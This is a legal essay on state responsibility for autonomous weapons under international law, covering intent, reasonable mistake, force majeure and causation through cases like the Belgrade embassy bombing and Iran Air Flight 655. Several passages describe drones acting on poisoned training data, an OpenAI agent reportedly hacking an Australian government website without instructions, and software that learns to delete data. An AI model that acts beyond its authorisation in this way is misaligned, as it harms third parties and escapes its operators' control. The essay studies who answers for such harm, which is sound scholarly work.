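- a warship's automated air defences shoot down an aircraft after mistaking whose it is;
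- a program built to protect a state's own networks malfunctions and attacks another country's;
- the operator of a failing combat drone drops its weapons over empty mountains, and they hit a village;
- a reconnaissance drone breaks down over another country and crashes, causing extensive harm.

Intent is also hard to prove. The British lawyer Ian Brownlie wrote in 1963 that an aggressive intention on the part of a state was "something of a chimera". Proof is even harder with autonomous weapons, because the deploying state holds the training records and orders that would show what its officers expected.

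Buchan examines recent practice through governments' published statements on cyber operations, which can easily spread further than planned. He finds that none makes intention or negligence a condition for breaching Article 2(4). Australia and New Zealand refer to effects that were "intended or reasonably expected", and the African Union to "expected" effects. The United States has asked whether an operation would "proximately result in" harm of the relevant kind. A US State Department lawyer mentioned intent in 2012, but only as one factor among several.

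This is Buchan's best evidence, but it is not conclusive. The passages deal mainly with which effects make a cyber operation serious enough to count as force, and a government can decide that without having considered weapons that fire by themselves. The passages may not mention intention because the drafters assumed a deliberate attack. Still, "intended or reasonably expected" is hard to reconcile with a strict rule of hostile intent, because it covers harm that the state foresaw but did not want.

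A court could also adopt negligence as the standard. Nigeria came close to arguing for this when Cameroon took it to the ICJ over the Bakassi Peninsula. Nigeria said that if the territory was not Nigerian, its troops were there through an honest belief or a reasonable mistake. The Court awarded the peninsula to Cameroon in 2002 and saw no need to decide whether Nigeria had breached Article 2(4). Iran also argued that gross negligence would not excuse the United States for shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Buchan rejects negligence because it would leave some of the same gaps as requiring intent and be nearly as hard to prove.

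### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

Both sides claim support from the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. US aircraft dropped five laser-guided bombs on the embassy. *Chinese Embassy Bombing in Belgrade* (Dumbaugh, 2000), a report for the US Congress, puts the toll at three dead and 27 wounded. The Americans had meant to hit a Yugoslav military procurement office. Their databases and map did not show that the embassy had moved in 1996, and several rounds of checking missed the error.

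If a breach of Article 2(4) requires hostile intent, the United States did not breach it in relation to China by bombing the Chinese embassy, because its quarrel was with Yugoslavia. Supporters of this requirement note that when China protested at the Security Council the next morning, it complained of a violation of its sovereignty and of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, and did not name Article 2(4). But China also said that NATO had "attacked" its embassy and that the bombing was unlawful whether deliberate or not, while Russia and Iraq spoke of violations of the UN Charter. Buchan concludes that all three states probably had Article 2(4) in mind and did not care about intention.

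The verbatim record, the United Nations' *Security Council 4000th meeting* (1999), supports him less than he suggests. He quotes from a press summary, the United Nations' *China, at Security Council Meeting, Registers Strongest Possible Protest* (1999), in which Russia seems to be talking about the embassy. In the full speech, the Russian ambassador accused NATO of violating the Charter before he mentioned the embassy, and went straight on to civilian casualties across Yugoslavia. He was most likely talking about the whole air campaign, which the Council had not authorised. Iraq did say that the embassy bombing itself violated the Charter. So did Cuba, but it insisted that the bombing was deliberate, so its view is weak evidence about unintended force.

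China's remark about intention came in a second speech, in reply to the Dutch ambassador, Peter van Walsum. He had argued that because nobody had deliberately targeted the embassy, the accident did not breach diplomatic immunity and was even less "an attack on the integrity of the country concerned". The quoted phrase echoes "territorial integrity" in Article 2(4), and his argument is the clearest statement of an intent requirement that any government made at the meeting. Buchan does not discuss it. The Netherlands was taking part in the bombing, so it had an interest in the answer. The Chinese ambassador called the argument absurd and said, "Deliberate or not, NATO's action was a blatant flouting of international law." But he was defending a convention on crimes against diplomats and did not mention the ban on force.

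The majority's use of the incident also has a weakness. Chinese officials doubted that the bombing was an accident, and Dumbaugh reports that state newspapers called it a deliberate act of aggression. A government that suspected a deliberate attack could have invoked Article 2(4) even under the strictest intent requirement, so China's failure to invoke it doesn't show that it thought hostile intent was missing.

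The Council avoided the question and made no finding on the use of force. A week after the bombing, it adopted a statement, printed in the United Nations' *Security Council Expresses Profound Regrets Over Bombing of Chinese Embassy* (1999), which said that states must respect the inviolability of diplomats and their premises "in all cases".

The two governments then agreed on payments without agreeing on legal liability. In July 1999 the United States agreed to pay $4.5 million for the dead and injured. According to Dumbaugh, US officials called the payment voluntary to avoid acknowledging legal liability. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Pay $4.5 Million for Bombing of Chinese Embassy in Yugoslavia* reported a concern that people might take it for compensation and bring similar claims. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs does call it compensation. In December the two sides signed agreements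 on property damage, which the State Department's legal adviser announced (U.S. State Department, *Transcript*, 1999). Washington would ask Congress for $28 million for the embassy, and China would pay $2.87 million for damage that demonstrators had done to US diplomatic buildings.

Even if China had accused the United States of breaching Article 2(4), the case could not have shown that intent is irrelevant, because the aircrew meant to bomb something and that general intent would have been enough for a breach.

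### A missile nobody meant to launch

On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan, a case that isolates the question of intent. The missile, which Pakistan's military said was unarmed, flew about 124 kilometres through Pakistani airspace and came down near the town of Mian Channu. It damaged civilian property but killed nobody.

Two days later India's defence ministry said that a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance had caused the launch. It called the incident "deeply regrettable" and announced an inquiry. Pakistan's foreign ministry summoned the Indian chargé d'affaires to protest against the "unprovoked violation of its airspace" and the danger to airliners and people on the ground. It asked for a joint investigation but did not get one. In August the Indian Air Force dismissed three officers, now blaming the launch on their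 departures from standard procedure. Pakistan rejected the inquiry's outcome and again asked for a joint investigation.

India did not breach Article 2(4) under any of the three versions of intent. It might have under Buchan's approach, but he also thinks the article covers only sufficiently serious force, and one unarmed missile that damaged some property may not be serious enough. Other scholars don't think force has to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

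Pakistan complained mainly about airspace and safety, which is consistent with the majority view. A simpler possible explanation is that Pakistan did not want to accuse another nuclear-armed state of an unlawful use of force over what looked like a mistake. There is some value in leaving governments that option. If every serious accident automatically breached one of the Charter's central rules, a government might find it harder to admit one within two days.

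### What an accident may breach instead

Pakistan had grounds for complaint even without Article 2(4), because states must respect each other's sovereignty over their territory and airspace. In *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty*, a 2026 post on the blog EJIL: Talk!, the international lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem takes two ways of breaching this duty from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*. A state can infringe another's territorial integrity, as when its missile lands there. It can also interfere with or take over functions that belong to government, for example by disabling the computers that run an election.

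The question of intent also arises for violations of sovereignty. Van Benthem asks what would follow if a state used an AI model for its own defence and the model attacked another state's systems without its operators' knowledge. In September 2026 news media reported a case close to this, in which an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website without instructions, though no state had deployed it. Some governments, including the United Kingdom's, also doubt that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. Sovereignty is a firmer basis for complaint about missiles and shells, and Pakistan protested about its airspace without suggesting that India's intentions mattered.

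It fits the ferry less well, because the drones fought outside A's territorial sea and a ship is not part of its flag state's territory. C would do better to rely on the law of the sea. In the *M/V Norstar* case (2019), the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that physical interference with a foreign ship's navigation on the high seas violates the freedom of navigation. The same freedom applies in the waters just beyond a territorial sea. No tribunal seems to have applied this to a stray missile, but making a hole in a ferry's hull is certainly interference. A could argue that its drones were government ships whose immunity B had to respect, but whether drones count as ships is unsettled.

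Which rule B broke may not matter much for C's $100 million, because under the Articles on State Responsibility a state must make full reparation for the injury caused by any internationally wrongful act. But a violation of Article 2(4) is a much more serious charge, and finding one bears more directly on whether anyone may respond with force.

### What each side could argue about the drones

If Article 2(4) prohibits only force used with hostile intent, A and B may both have complied with it. A's officers did not set out to attack B. B's officers sent their fleet on patrol without expecting to meet A's, and they had no quarrel with C.

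A can reply that B did decide to use force, in advance, when it trained its drones to fire on anything that shot in their direction. A state that lays mines in a strait does not know whose ship will hit them, but it can hardly call the explosions unintended. If a court accepted that reasoning, B's standing rule would count as hostile intent against whoever triggered it, and A could win.

C still could not, because its ferry had not fired at anyone. It would need the general version, under which B meant to use force against the attackers and is responsible for where the missile went. This combination seems the most sensible way to apply an intent requirement to a weapon that a state has armed and programmed to fire under set conditions, and it would give C most of what Buchan wants for it. It would not help the victims of a surveillance drone that falls on a village, since nobody authorised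 the use of force by that drone in any circumstances.

A's warning shots are different because they damaged nothing. Buchan defines force by its effects, so on his account they were probably not a use of force, though they may have been an unlawful threat. He accepts that a threat requires intention, but lawyers for B or C could find that intention in the design, because A's engineers chose warning shots to frighten strangers away.

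If a court followed Buchan and dropped the intent requirement altogether, B could no longer rely on its officers' intentions. It would have to argue that A's sonar and warning shots caused the damage, or that it was a reasonable mistake for B's drones to treat those shots as an attack.

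## Reasonable mistakes and events beyond control as defences

B's drones mistook warning shots for an attack. Whether B can use this mistake as a defence depends on the standard of care, meaning how hard a state must try to comply with a rule to avoid responsibility when it gets the facts wrong. Deeks, who devised the drone scenario, found only a few studies of the standard for mistaken self-defence and none that dealt with AI, so she calls her own answers tentative.

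Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" but does not address a state that wrongly believes one is occurring. The Articles on State Responsibility leave such questions to the primary rules, and mistake is not among the six excuses the Articles list: consent, self-defence, countermeasures, force majeure, distress and necessity. *Mistake of Fact in Public International Law* (Hernández Páez, 2024) describes an "apparent silence" in the law of state responsibility about errors of fact, even though states have often broken international law unintentionally.

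The law of armed conflict gives more guidance. Tribunals and military manuals usually judge a strike by what a reasonable commander would have done with the same information. Pacholska argues that a commander who takes every feasible precaution and still attacks civilians by an honest and reasonable mistake has not breached the duty to distinguish them from military targets. She relies partly on a 2005 award in which a claims commission accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property during the war with Ethiopia, but saw no evidence that Eritrea had meant to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. The same standard might not apply to the first shot in peacetime, because soldiers in a war may already fire at the enemy, whereas B's fleet needed a legal reason to fire at all.

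### How careful a state must be

On the strictest view, which is also the most literal reading of Article 51, the Charter imposes an obligation of result. A state may use force in self-defence only if an attack is really taking place or, in some governments' view, is imminent. If neither was true, the state has done wrong however carefully it checked. An old precedent for this view dates from October 1904, when Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British trawlers near the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. An international commission of inquiry found the opening of fire unjustifiable because no torpedo boats had been there. *The Downing of Flight PS752* (2021) treats this as absolute liability, because the commission reached its finding without holding the Russian commander negligent. But the commission was not interpreting a general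 ban on force, since none existed in 1904.

The international lawyer Marko Milanovic tentatively suggests allowing for mistakes that are "honest and objectively reasonable". The state must really have believed that it was under attack, and a reasonable state with the same information would probably have believed it too. He would limit this to cases where a state has to defend itself at once, with no other means available and "no moment of deliberation". That last phrase comes from the US statesman Daniel Webster, who was writing about the 1837 British raid on the steamer *Caroline*. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* also uses a test of reasonableness, and would judge a state on what it could know at the time.

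Some writers propose a middle position. Regojo Montero (2022), in *Mistakes of Fact in Use of Force Against Civilian Aircraft*, a Spanish law student's thesis, argues that a state should remain responsible for a reasonable mistake but face lighter consequences. Vidmar separates justifications, which make force lawful, from excuses, which leave it unlawful but reduce the consequences. Vidmar is writing about humanitarian intervention, but the distinction also suits mistakes well. A court could find that B had no right to fire but still decline to treat it as an aggressor.

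Deeks treats good faith and objective reasonableness as the minimum standard. For machines that can start a conflict, she would require a higher one, which she calls "abundance of caution".

### Iran Air Flight 655

Governments have had to take positions on a similar mistake made by people. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board.

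Iran and Iraq had been at war for almost eight years, and both had attacked merchant ships in the Persian Gulf. Several navies had sent warships to protect them. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. On the morning of 3 July the *Vincennes* was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when its radar picked up an aircraft 47 nautical miles away. The US government described what the crew believed in a pleading printed in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988* (2000):

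- The aircraft had taken off from an airfield shared by civilian and military planes, to which Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters.
- It was heading towards the ship and getting closer.
- The crew thought they had picked up an identification signal typical of military aircraft.
- Nobody on the aircraft answered eleven radio warnings, four on the civilian distress frequency and seven on the military one.
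- An Iranian patrol plane was flying nearby and could have been guiding an attack.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, displayed the aircraft as a symbol with a course and speed but could not determine its size or type. The crew had flight timetables, but Flight 655 had left 27 minutes late. The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the aircraft. He had planned to fire when it was 20 nautical miles away but waited while his crew repeated the warnings. His two missiles hit the airliner about eight miles from the ship.

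Crew members reported that the airliner was descending, but the ship's own recordings later showed that it had been climbing steadily and sending a civilian code. It was also inside a commercial air corridor, although Iranian military aircraft sometimes used those corridors. The United States conceded in its pleading that some of the data did not fit an attacking aircraft.

The United States maintained that it had acted in self-defence. A Navy inquiry concluded that the captain had been prudent, given the time and information he had, and that no American had been negligent. It blamed Iran for letting an airliner fly low over a battle. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, also investigated. *A Comprehensive Analysis of Legal Issues*, an American study of the case, reports that both inquiries found the mistake reasonable, whereas *The Downing of Flight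 PS752* says ICAO did not address whether it was. The American pleading relies on ICAO's finding that the crew "perceived" a military aircraft with hostile intentions. That wording supports the second reading, because it describes the crew's belief without endorsing it.

Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in May 1989. It relied on two aviation treaties and later added a 1955 treaty of friendship between the two countries, under which it complained of illegal force and interference with its commerce and navigation. In a later filing, *Observations and Submissions*, Iran partly blamed the loss of the aircraft on a "profoundly hostile" American policy in the Gulf. It also disputed that the airliner's crew could have heard or understood the warnings. The United States replied that the Court had no jurisdiction under any of the treaties. It argued that one of the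 aviation treaties dealt with crimes by individuals, and that the law of armed conflict governed warships' actions in battle.

Iran wanted other governments to condemn the United States, but they did not. The UN Security Council expressed "deep distress" in a unanimous resolution. The ICAO Council deplored the use of weapons against civil aircraft and made safety recommendations. Milanovic infers from their statements that Britain, France, Italy, Germany, Japan, Argentina and Brazil apparently accepted the American suggestion that a state might not be legally responsible when it acts on a mistake of fact. This is the best evidence that governments support his standard, but it is not very strong, because Britain, France and Italy had their own warships in the Gulf and might have needed the same defence.

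The United States had announced within days that it would pay the victims' families. Vice President George Bush called the payments voluntary and *ex gratia*, meaning made without admitting a legal duty. The government later set them at $250,000 for each victim who had earned a wage and $100,000 for each who had not. Some relatives of non-Iranian victims accepted, but Iran did not let its citizens take the money while the case was pending.

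The International Court of Justice never ruled on the case. Iran and the United States told the Court in August 1994 that they were negotiating, and they signed a set of agreements on 9 February 1996, according to the Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran United States Claims Tribunal* (2016). *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*, the Court's notice of discontinuance, records that its president removed the case from the list on 22 February.

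The United States agreed to pay $131.8 million. Under the International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, $61.8 million went to the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims, an average of about $249,000 per victim. The other $70 million went towards separate financial disputes. A 1996 award by the Iran-US Claims Tribunal, which handles claims between the two countries, mentions the balance of a dollar account and money formerly held at a Philadelphia bank. The agreement recorded the "deep regret" of the US and stated that it would not set a legal precedent.

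The voluntary payments do not show that the two governments thought the shooting lawful, because, as Pacholska points out, states also make *ex gratia* payments for obvious violations. The case firmly establishes only that a government can compensate the victims of a mistake while refusing to say whether it broke the law.

### What a reasonable state would do with a machine

Milanovic's test fits the captain of the *Vincennes* better than it fits B. The captain had less than four minutes to decide and thought his crew might die. The people who trained B's fleet to answer every shot with missiles had months to think and were not under fire. They should get little of the leniency that the law might show to someone who had no time to deliberate.

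A drone has no honest beliefs either, so a court would again have to look at the people behind it, and there may be many of them. Bo argues in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that targeting errors often come from linked human and machine failures, and that militaries can use the word "mistake" to play down a failure of the whole system. She is writing about war crimes, but the point applies equally to states. Hathaway and Khan (2024) likewise argue in *“Mistakes” In War* that the law makes states, not only individuals, responsible for preventing certain mistakes.

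Deeks therefore asks what a reasonable state would have done before it deployed the system. It would train the system on enough good data and test it thoroughly, first in development and then in realistic conditions. It would keep in mind that other states' autonomous systems may be out there. It would make sure that the system used force only when necessary and in proportion to the threat, and would put it through a legal review. She then adds checks that she expects to be more controversial:

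- demanding a very high level of confidence in the system's performance;
- having friendly hackers try to break into it;
- running it against an adversarial system, either the state's own or an ally's.

Deeks thinks a reasonable state would already do all of this, because the technology is new and an error could start a war. If governments thought this went beyond ordinary reasonableness, she proposes that they adopt "abundance of caution" as a separate, higher standard, modelled on the precautionary approach states sometimes take to hazards when the science is uncertain. Under either standard, she would put the burden of proof on the state whose system made the mistake.

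She then applies this to the two fleets. A's design did not necessarily violate the ban on force. The US Navy's handbook, for instance, states that warning shots are not a use of force. But A may have been unreasonable in treating jamming, which is not very threatening, as a reason to fire, and in not requiring its drones to try other warnings first. B has a better argument about the moment of firing, because its drones were in international waters, where B could reasonably take underwater shots for a hostile act. But no human life was at risk on B's side, so it is less clear that B needed to fire back.

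Deeks finds B's response hard to judge on its own, but she is more definite about the encounter as a whole. She suggests that in 2015 such an escalation might have been rare enough to count as force majeure. But states now use so many underwater drones that it is "eminently foreseeable", and she thinks the better view is that both states acted unreasonably by failing to foresee it. Trials against adversarial models would have led them to raise the threshold at which their drones respond to other drones.

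Her verdict is convincing for this encounter. B could have found its problem without access to A's software by using a test vehicle that fired a warning shot, a signal navies have used for centuries. A could have found its own problem by jamming its drones' sonar in a test. The argument would be weaker if two adaptive systems had interacted in a way that no sensible set of trials would have revealed. A reasonableness test protects states in exactly those cases, so no state would be held responsible for the least predictable accidents.

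### Force majeure, condition by condition

A state that pleads force majeure accepts that its conduct did not meet its obligation and asks to be excused. Albader (2023), in *Exploring the Applicability of Force Majeure for AI Mistakes in Armed Conflict*, examines each condition in Article 23 and concludes that the plea should never succeed for autonomous weapons. She deals with breaches of the law of armed conflict, but the same conditions apply to other obligations.

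The state must first point to an irresistible force or an unforeseen event. One tribunal accepted the plea when enemy action destroyed a lighthouse that Greece had requisitioned from French owners. Albader doubts that a weapon's malfunction can qualify. She cites a South African gun that killed several soldiers in 2007, and argues that such accidents have put every state on notice that weapons can malfunction. This goes too far, because a state can know that guns sometimes fail without foreseeing a particular failure. Deeks's reasoning is narrower and works better, because she thinks A and B should have foreseen the specific kind of escalation that took place.

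The event must also have been beyond the state's control. Albader argues that a malfunction never is, because the state chose to deploy the weapon. Pacholska, by contrast, writes that lawyers usually regard a simple mechanical malfunction as force majeure, though she distinguishes it from a failure in design. Older UN work partly supports her, since it accepted that bombs accidentally released from an aircraft in distress might qualify. Even Pacholska's view would not help A or B, because every drone in the encounter worked as designed.

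Compliance must also have been materially impossible, not just difficult. B would argue that nobody could have reached its drones in time to stop them. That was true once they were on patrol, but B was obliged to refrain from unlawful force, and it could have done so by programming the drones to withdraw.

Even then the defence fails if the situation was due to the state's own conduct. Albader cites a case from 1906, when a French warship's crew killed an American on a passing ship during firing practice. France had not meant to hurt anyone, but it had been careless and had to pay. The International Law Commission's commentary gives more leeway to a state that contributed unwittingly and in good faith. A and B could both invoke that passage, but their argument would be weak, since their own firing rules caused nearly everything that happened.

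Article 23 also denies the defence to a state that has assumed the risk. Albader argues that this defeats every plea about an autonomous weapon, because a state that deploys one knows it may malfunction or be hacked. She compares this to the 1972 convention under which states pay for damage that their space objects cause on Earth. The comparison shows the weakness of her argument, because states expressly accepted that liability in a treaty. The Commission's commentary requires an assumption of risk to be unequivocal and directed towards those to whom the state owes the obligation, and merely launching a drone hardly meets that test. Albader also urges states to create a framework in which they accept all such risks, and her argument is more persuasive as a case for that new rule than as an account of current law.

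The last obstacle is Article 26, which does not let any of the excuses cover a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states cannot contract out of it. The ban on aggression is a peremptory norm. Many lawyers, including Regojo Montero, think the whole ban on force in Article 2(4) is too. If they are right, force majeure could never excuse unlawful force, however blameless the state. It could still excuse breaches of lesser obligations, such as B's duty not to interfere with the navigation of C's ferry.

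### When another state has poisoned the data

Data poisoning is the hardest case for these rules, because the state whose weapons fired is also a victim. In one of Deeks's companion scenarios, a rival corrupts the data a state uses to train its underwater drones. The drones mistake a neighbouring country's cruise ship, with 1,000 passengers, for a warship about to attack. They fire missiles at the ship and at a naval operations centre on the neighbour's territory. The rival knows that something like this might happen, but does not necessarily want it to.

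If the rival interfered before the deploying state tested its drones, Deeks thinks the deploying state is probably responsible, provided that a reasonable state would have protected its data and run tests that could expose the corruption. If the rival interfered after testing and got past reasonable security, the deploying state can argue that it took all the care the law required. Deeks would also consider whether the drones could disable themselves after a hack.

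That state might also plead force majeure. It could hardly call the event unforeseen, because poisoning is a well-known form of attack. It could more plausibly claim an irresistible force if the rival defeated good defences, and Albader concedes that hacking gives states a stronger argument than malfunction does. She still rejects the argument, because no autonomous system is completely safe from hackers and a state could escape responsibility every time someone broke into one of its weapons. Her concern about abuse is reasonable, but her rule would treat a state with excellent security no better than one that left its training data unprotected. Deeks leaves the question open under an ordinary standard of reasonableness. Under "abundance of caution", she would probably hold the deploying state responsible unless it had very strong cybersecurity and could not reasonably have foreseen that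 anyone had the skill to breach it.

Another possible defence, coercion, does not fit this case well. Under Article 18, a state that knowingly coerces another into an act is responsible for that act, but coercion normally means putting pressure on a government that knows what it is being made to do, and here the government did not know. Deeks thinks the rival has in effect hijacked the system, but the navy itself sent out the drones with corrupted training, so a launch by them is still the navy's act and the navy needs a defence.

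The neighbour may also have a claim against the rival. Deeks says few lawyers would call the poisoning itself a use of force, but the case for holding the rival responsible for the missiles is stronger if it could foresee them. Otherwise, the rival's wrong would be an unlawful intervention against the state whose drones it corrupted, which would do little to help the cruise ship's owners.

### Who bears the loss if nobody did wrong

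If a court rejected Deeks's verdict and found that A and B had each made a reasonable mistake, neither would have violated the ban on force under Milanovic's standard, so neither would owe reparation for such a violation. A would have to bear the loss of its fleet. If C's claim failed for the same reason, C would have to bear $100 million of damage to a ferry that had nothing to do with the fight.

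C has a good reply, because B mistook A, not the ferry, for an attacker. Even if A really had attacked, B's right of self-defence would have been against A, and the Commission's commentary on Article 21 leaves open how lawful self-defence affects third states. B's mistaken belief in an attack can hardly give it more protection against C than a real attack would. In this respect C is better placed than Iran was in 1988, when the crew of the *Vincennes* mistook the airliner itself for the threat. C could still lose if the court required hostile intent, or if it treated the stray missile as another reasonable mistake.

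C might then turn to Article 27(b), which says that relying on one of the excuses in the Articles is "without prejudice to" the question of compensation for material loss. The Commission was concerned that a state might otherwise protect its own interests at the expense of an innocent state. So a state with a valid plea of force majeure may still have to pay for the damage it caused.

The clause's reach is uncertain. It keeps the question of compensation open without itself creating a duty to pay, and the commentary leaves it to the states concerned to agree whether any is due and how much. "Material loss" is also narrower than the injury for which a wrongdoer must make reparation. It would cover repairs to the ferry but not the affront to C.

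The main dispute is whether Article 27(b) applies to reasonable mistakes. It covers the excuses in the Articles, and mistake is not one of them. If a reasonable mistake means that B never breached its obligation, B has nothing to excuse and the clause does not apply. The legal scholar Yaël Ronen has relied on Article 27(b) to argue that a state may still owe compensation, which Deeks accepts as possible but open to debate. Ronen's position is fairer to C but harder to reconcile with the text. If the clause does not cover mistakes, however, C would oddly have a better claim to compensation if B pleaded force majeure than if B pleaded a reasonable mistake, which would give B a reason to plead mistake.

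B could still offer an *ex gratia* payment, as the United States did in 1988, but C would have no right to one. If the court instead follows Deeks and finds both states careless, C can claim from both A and B, and each state will argue that the other's drones caused the damage.

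## Who caused the harm when several states' systems contributed

A court hearing C's claim would have to deal with causation twice. It would first decide whether A or B broke a rule, which can depend on causation because some rules prohibit causing a particular result. If it found a breach, it would then decide which losses the breach caused, because Article 31 of the Articles on State Responsibility limits reparation to the injury caused by the wrongful act. Buchan writes about causation at the stage of breach. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter does not mention causation, so he borrows his tests from judgments about reparation.

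Causation is important to his wider argument because he thinks force can be unlawful without intent, so he needs another limit on what a state answers for. He again cites governments' statements on cyber operations as evidence that they accept this limit. Denmark, Estonia and the Czech Republic, for example, say that an operation must "result in" the use of force. In the usual problem case, a state locks a hospital's computers to extort money, and patients die because their doctors cannot treat them. Whether the state used force depends on whether the deaths count as an effect of the attack.

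### Every step was necessary

Lawyers divide causation into two parts: factual causation, which is whether the conduct contributed to the harm, and legal causation, which is whether the link is close enough to make responsibility fair. For factual causation, international tribunals mostly use the "but for" test, under which conduct is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it.

Every step of the encounter between the drones passes this test. B's missile hit the ferry, and removing any one of A's sonar, B's jamming or A's warning shots would have prevented the launch, so both states are factual causes of the damage. The decisions to deploy the two fleets and the ferry company's decision to sail that day also pass. The test therefore gives a court no way to choose between A and B.

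The but-for test can also exclude conduct that obviously mattered. Suppose a missile from each fleet had hit the ferry at the same moment, and either alone would have done the whole $100 million of damage. A and B could each say that the damage would have happened without its missile, so neither missile would count as a cause. Buchan gives a similar example in which several states attack the same military communications system at once.

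Some legal scholars repair the test by treating conduct as a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set. This works as follows:

1. List the conditions that existed: A's missile, B's missile, the ferry's position and the strength of its hull.
2. Pick a set of them that was enough for the damage without B's missile, namely A's missile, the position and the hull.
3. Remove A's missile from that set. The remaining conditions are no longer enough, so A's missile was a cause.
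4. Do the same for B's missile, which turns out to be a cause too.

The method also works in harder cases. If it takes two hits to sink a ship and three states each hit it once, no single hit is enough to sink it, and none is necessary, because the other two would have sunk it anyway. But each hit is a necessary part of a pair that is enough to sink the ship, so all three are causes.

Buchan sees little sign that international courts or governments have adopted this test. Nollkaemper, d'Aspremont and colleagues (2020) are more open to it, and in *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* they list it as one way to identify causes when several states produce an injury together. They also list a looser test of whether a state's conduct played more than a minimal role. They would count both attacks as causes if Iraq and the United States bombed the same hospital at the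 same time, because each attack would have been enough on its own. A court would surely find some way to avoid clearing both states. The ferry does not raise this difficulty, because only B's missile hit it.

### How close the link has to be

Tribunals disagree more about legal causation. In the *Trail Smelter* case, which concerned fumes that drifted from Canada into the United States, the arbitrators refused to compensate for damage that was "too indirect, remote, and uncertain to be appraised". Courts and governments have since used at least three standards to decide which damage is too remote.

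Directness is the simplest standard. On a strict reading, a state is responsible only for what its conduct causes in one step. B's missiles meet that standard, but A's warning shots do not, because B's launch came between them and the harm. In its statement on cyber operations, Norway treats directness as an important indicator. Buchan considers it a drawback that the standard leaves out indirect effects, which are common with new technologies. The umpire in a 1923 arbitration between the United States and Germany called the distinction between direct and indirect causes "illusory and fanciful".

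Several American statements use a looser standard, proximity, which requires only that the harm be close enough to the conduct to justify responsibility. A's warning shots could meet that standard, but it hardly helps a court decide whether they were close enough to the harm.

Buchan prefers a test of reasonable foreseeability, which depends on whether a reasonable state in the same position would have expected the harm. Australia, New Zealand and the African Union use similar language. Arbitrators applied the idea in 1928, holding that Germany should have foreseen an uprising that followed its attack on a Portuguese colony. In 1956 another tribunal described some damage as neither a foreseeable nor a normal consequence of an evacuation.

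Applied to the damage to the ferry, the standards would probably give these results:

| | Directness, read strictly | Proximity | Reasonable foreseeability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's sonar | No | Probably not | Doubtful |
| B's jamming | No | Probably not | Doubtful |
| A's warning shots | No | Arguable | Yes, if A should have expected armed drones and shipping nearby |
| B's missiles | Yes | Yes | Yes, if B should have expected shipping nearby |

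Buchan argues that officers can apply foreseeability before they launch a system and that courts can apply it consistently afterwards. He also sees it as a compromise, since a state would not be responsible for everything that follows from its conduct but would be responsible for harm that any sensible government would have foreseen.

Critics object that people can foresee almost anything, so the standard could lead to "infinite liability". Buchan reasonably replies that the test is objective, but he words it in two ways. In his definition, a reasonable state would have foreseen that the harm *would* occur in the ordinary course of events. In some of his examples, it is enough that the state should have foreseen that harm *might* occur. B's admiral would not have expected any particular patrol to end with a damaged ferry, so B could escape responsibility under the stricter wording but probably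 not under the looser one. The looser wording fits Buchan's conclusions better, but it also strengthens the critics' objection, and he does not say how likely the harm has to be.

A claimant at the International Court of Justice (ICJ) could not assume that foreseeability is enough. In *Armed Activities (Judgment)* (2022), which fixed what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) for unlawful conduct during the Congo wars, the court again required a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus". It added that the necessary link may vary with the rule the state has broken. C's lawyers would have to persuade the court that the link between A's warning shots and the harm was "sufficiently" direct, even though B's drones fired the missile.

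### What a state should have seen coming

Buchan is strictest about systems that a state has not properly trained and tested. If a state deploys software without reasonable confidence about which targets it can attack or how far it can spread, he considers almost all of the resulting effects foreseeable. He similarly holds a state responsible if its surveillance drone crashes abroad in a forecast storm, but not in a freak one.

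Hacking complicates the question because the hacker's act comes between the state's conduct and the harm. Lawyers call an act that breaks the chain of causation a *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act. Buchan argues that a hacker's act breaks the chain only if the deploying state could not reasonably have foreseen it. By this test, a state with rigorous training processes and a secure system would not be responsible for what a hacker made the system do, but a state that knew of a weakness would be. Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, agrees, and argues that data poisoning and similar attacks are now so well documented that only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break the chain.

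Jamming can make two states responsible for the same damage. Suppose a third state jams a reconnaissance drone and it crashes into a village. The state that deployed the drone is responsible if its tests were inadequate or if jamming had already brought down a similar drone. The jamming state is also responsible if it should have expected a crash. It is not responsible if it could reasonably have expected only to cut the drone's link to its operator. The same reasoning applies to a state that tricks another's weapon. If State D had played the sound of gunfire to B's drones, a reasonable state in D's position would have expected them to shoot, so D would also be a legal cause of the damage.

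In one of Buchan's hardest examples, a state plants a program like Stuxnet in a nuclear plant's closed network, and a technician accidentally releases it onto the internet. The state is responsible for damage in other countries, even if it took reasonable steps to confine the program to the plant, because such escapes are foreseeable.

He then imagines software that a state sends to copy data secretly but that learns to delete data or shut down networks, a capability its developers never gave it. He believed technology had not reached that stage, but the OpenAI agent that reportedly hacked an Australian government website suggests that it is at least very close. He thinks states should not deploy systems whose behaviour they cannot predict with reasonable confidence, and that those that do should be responsible for any force that results.

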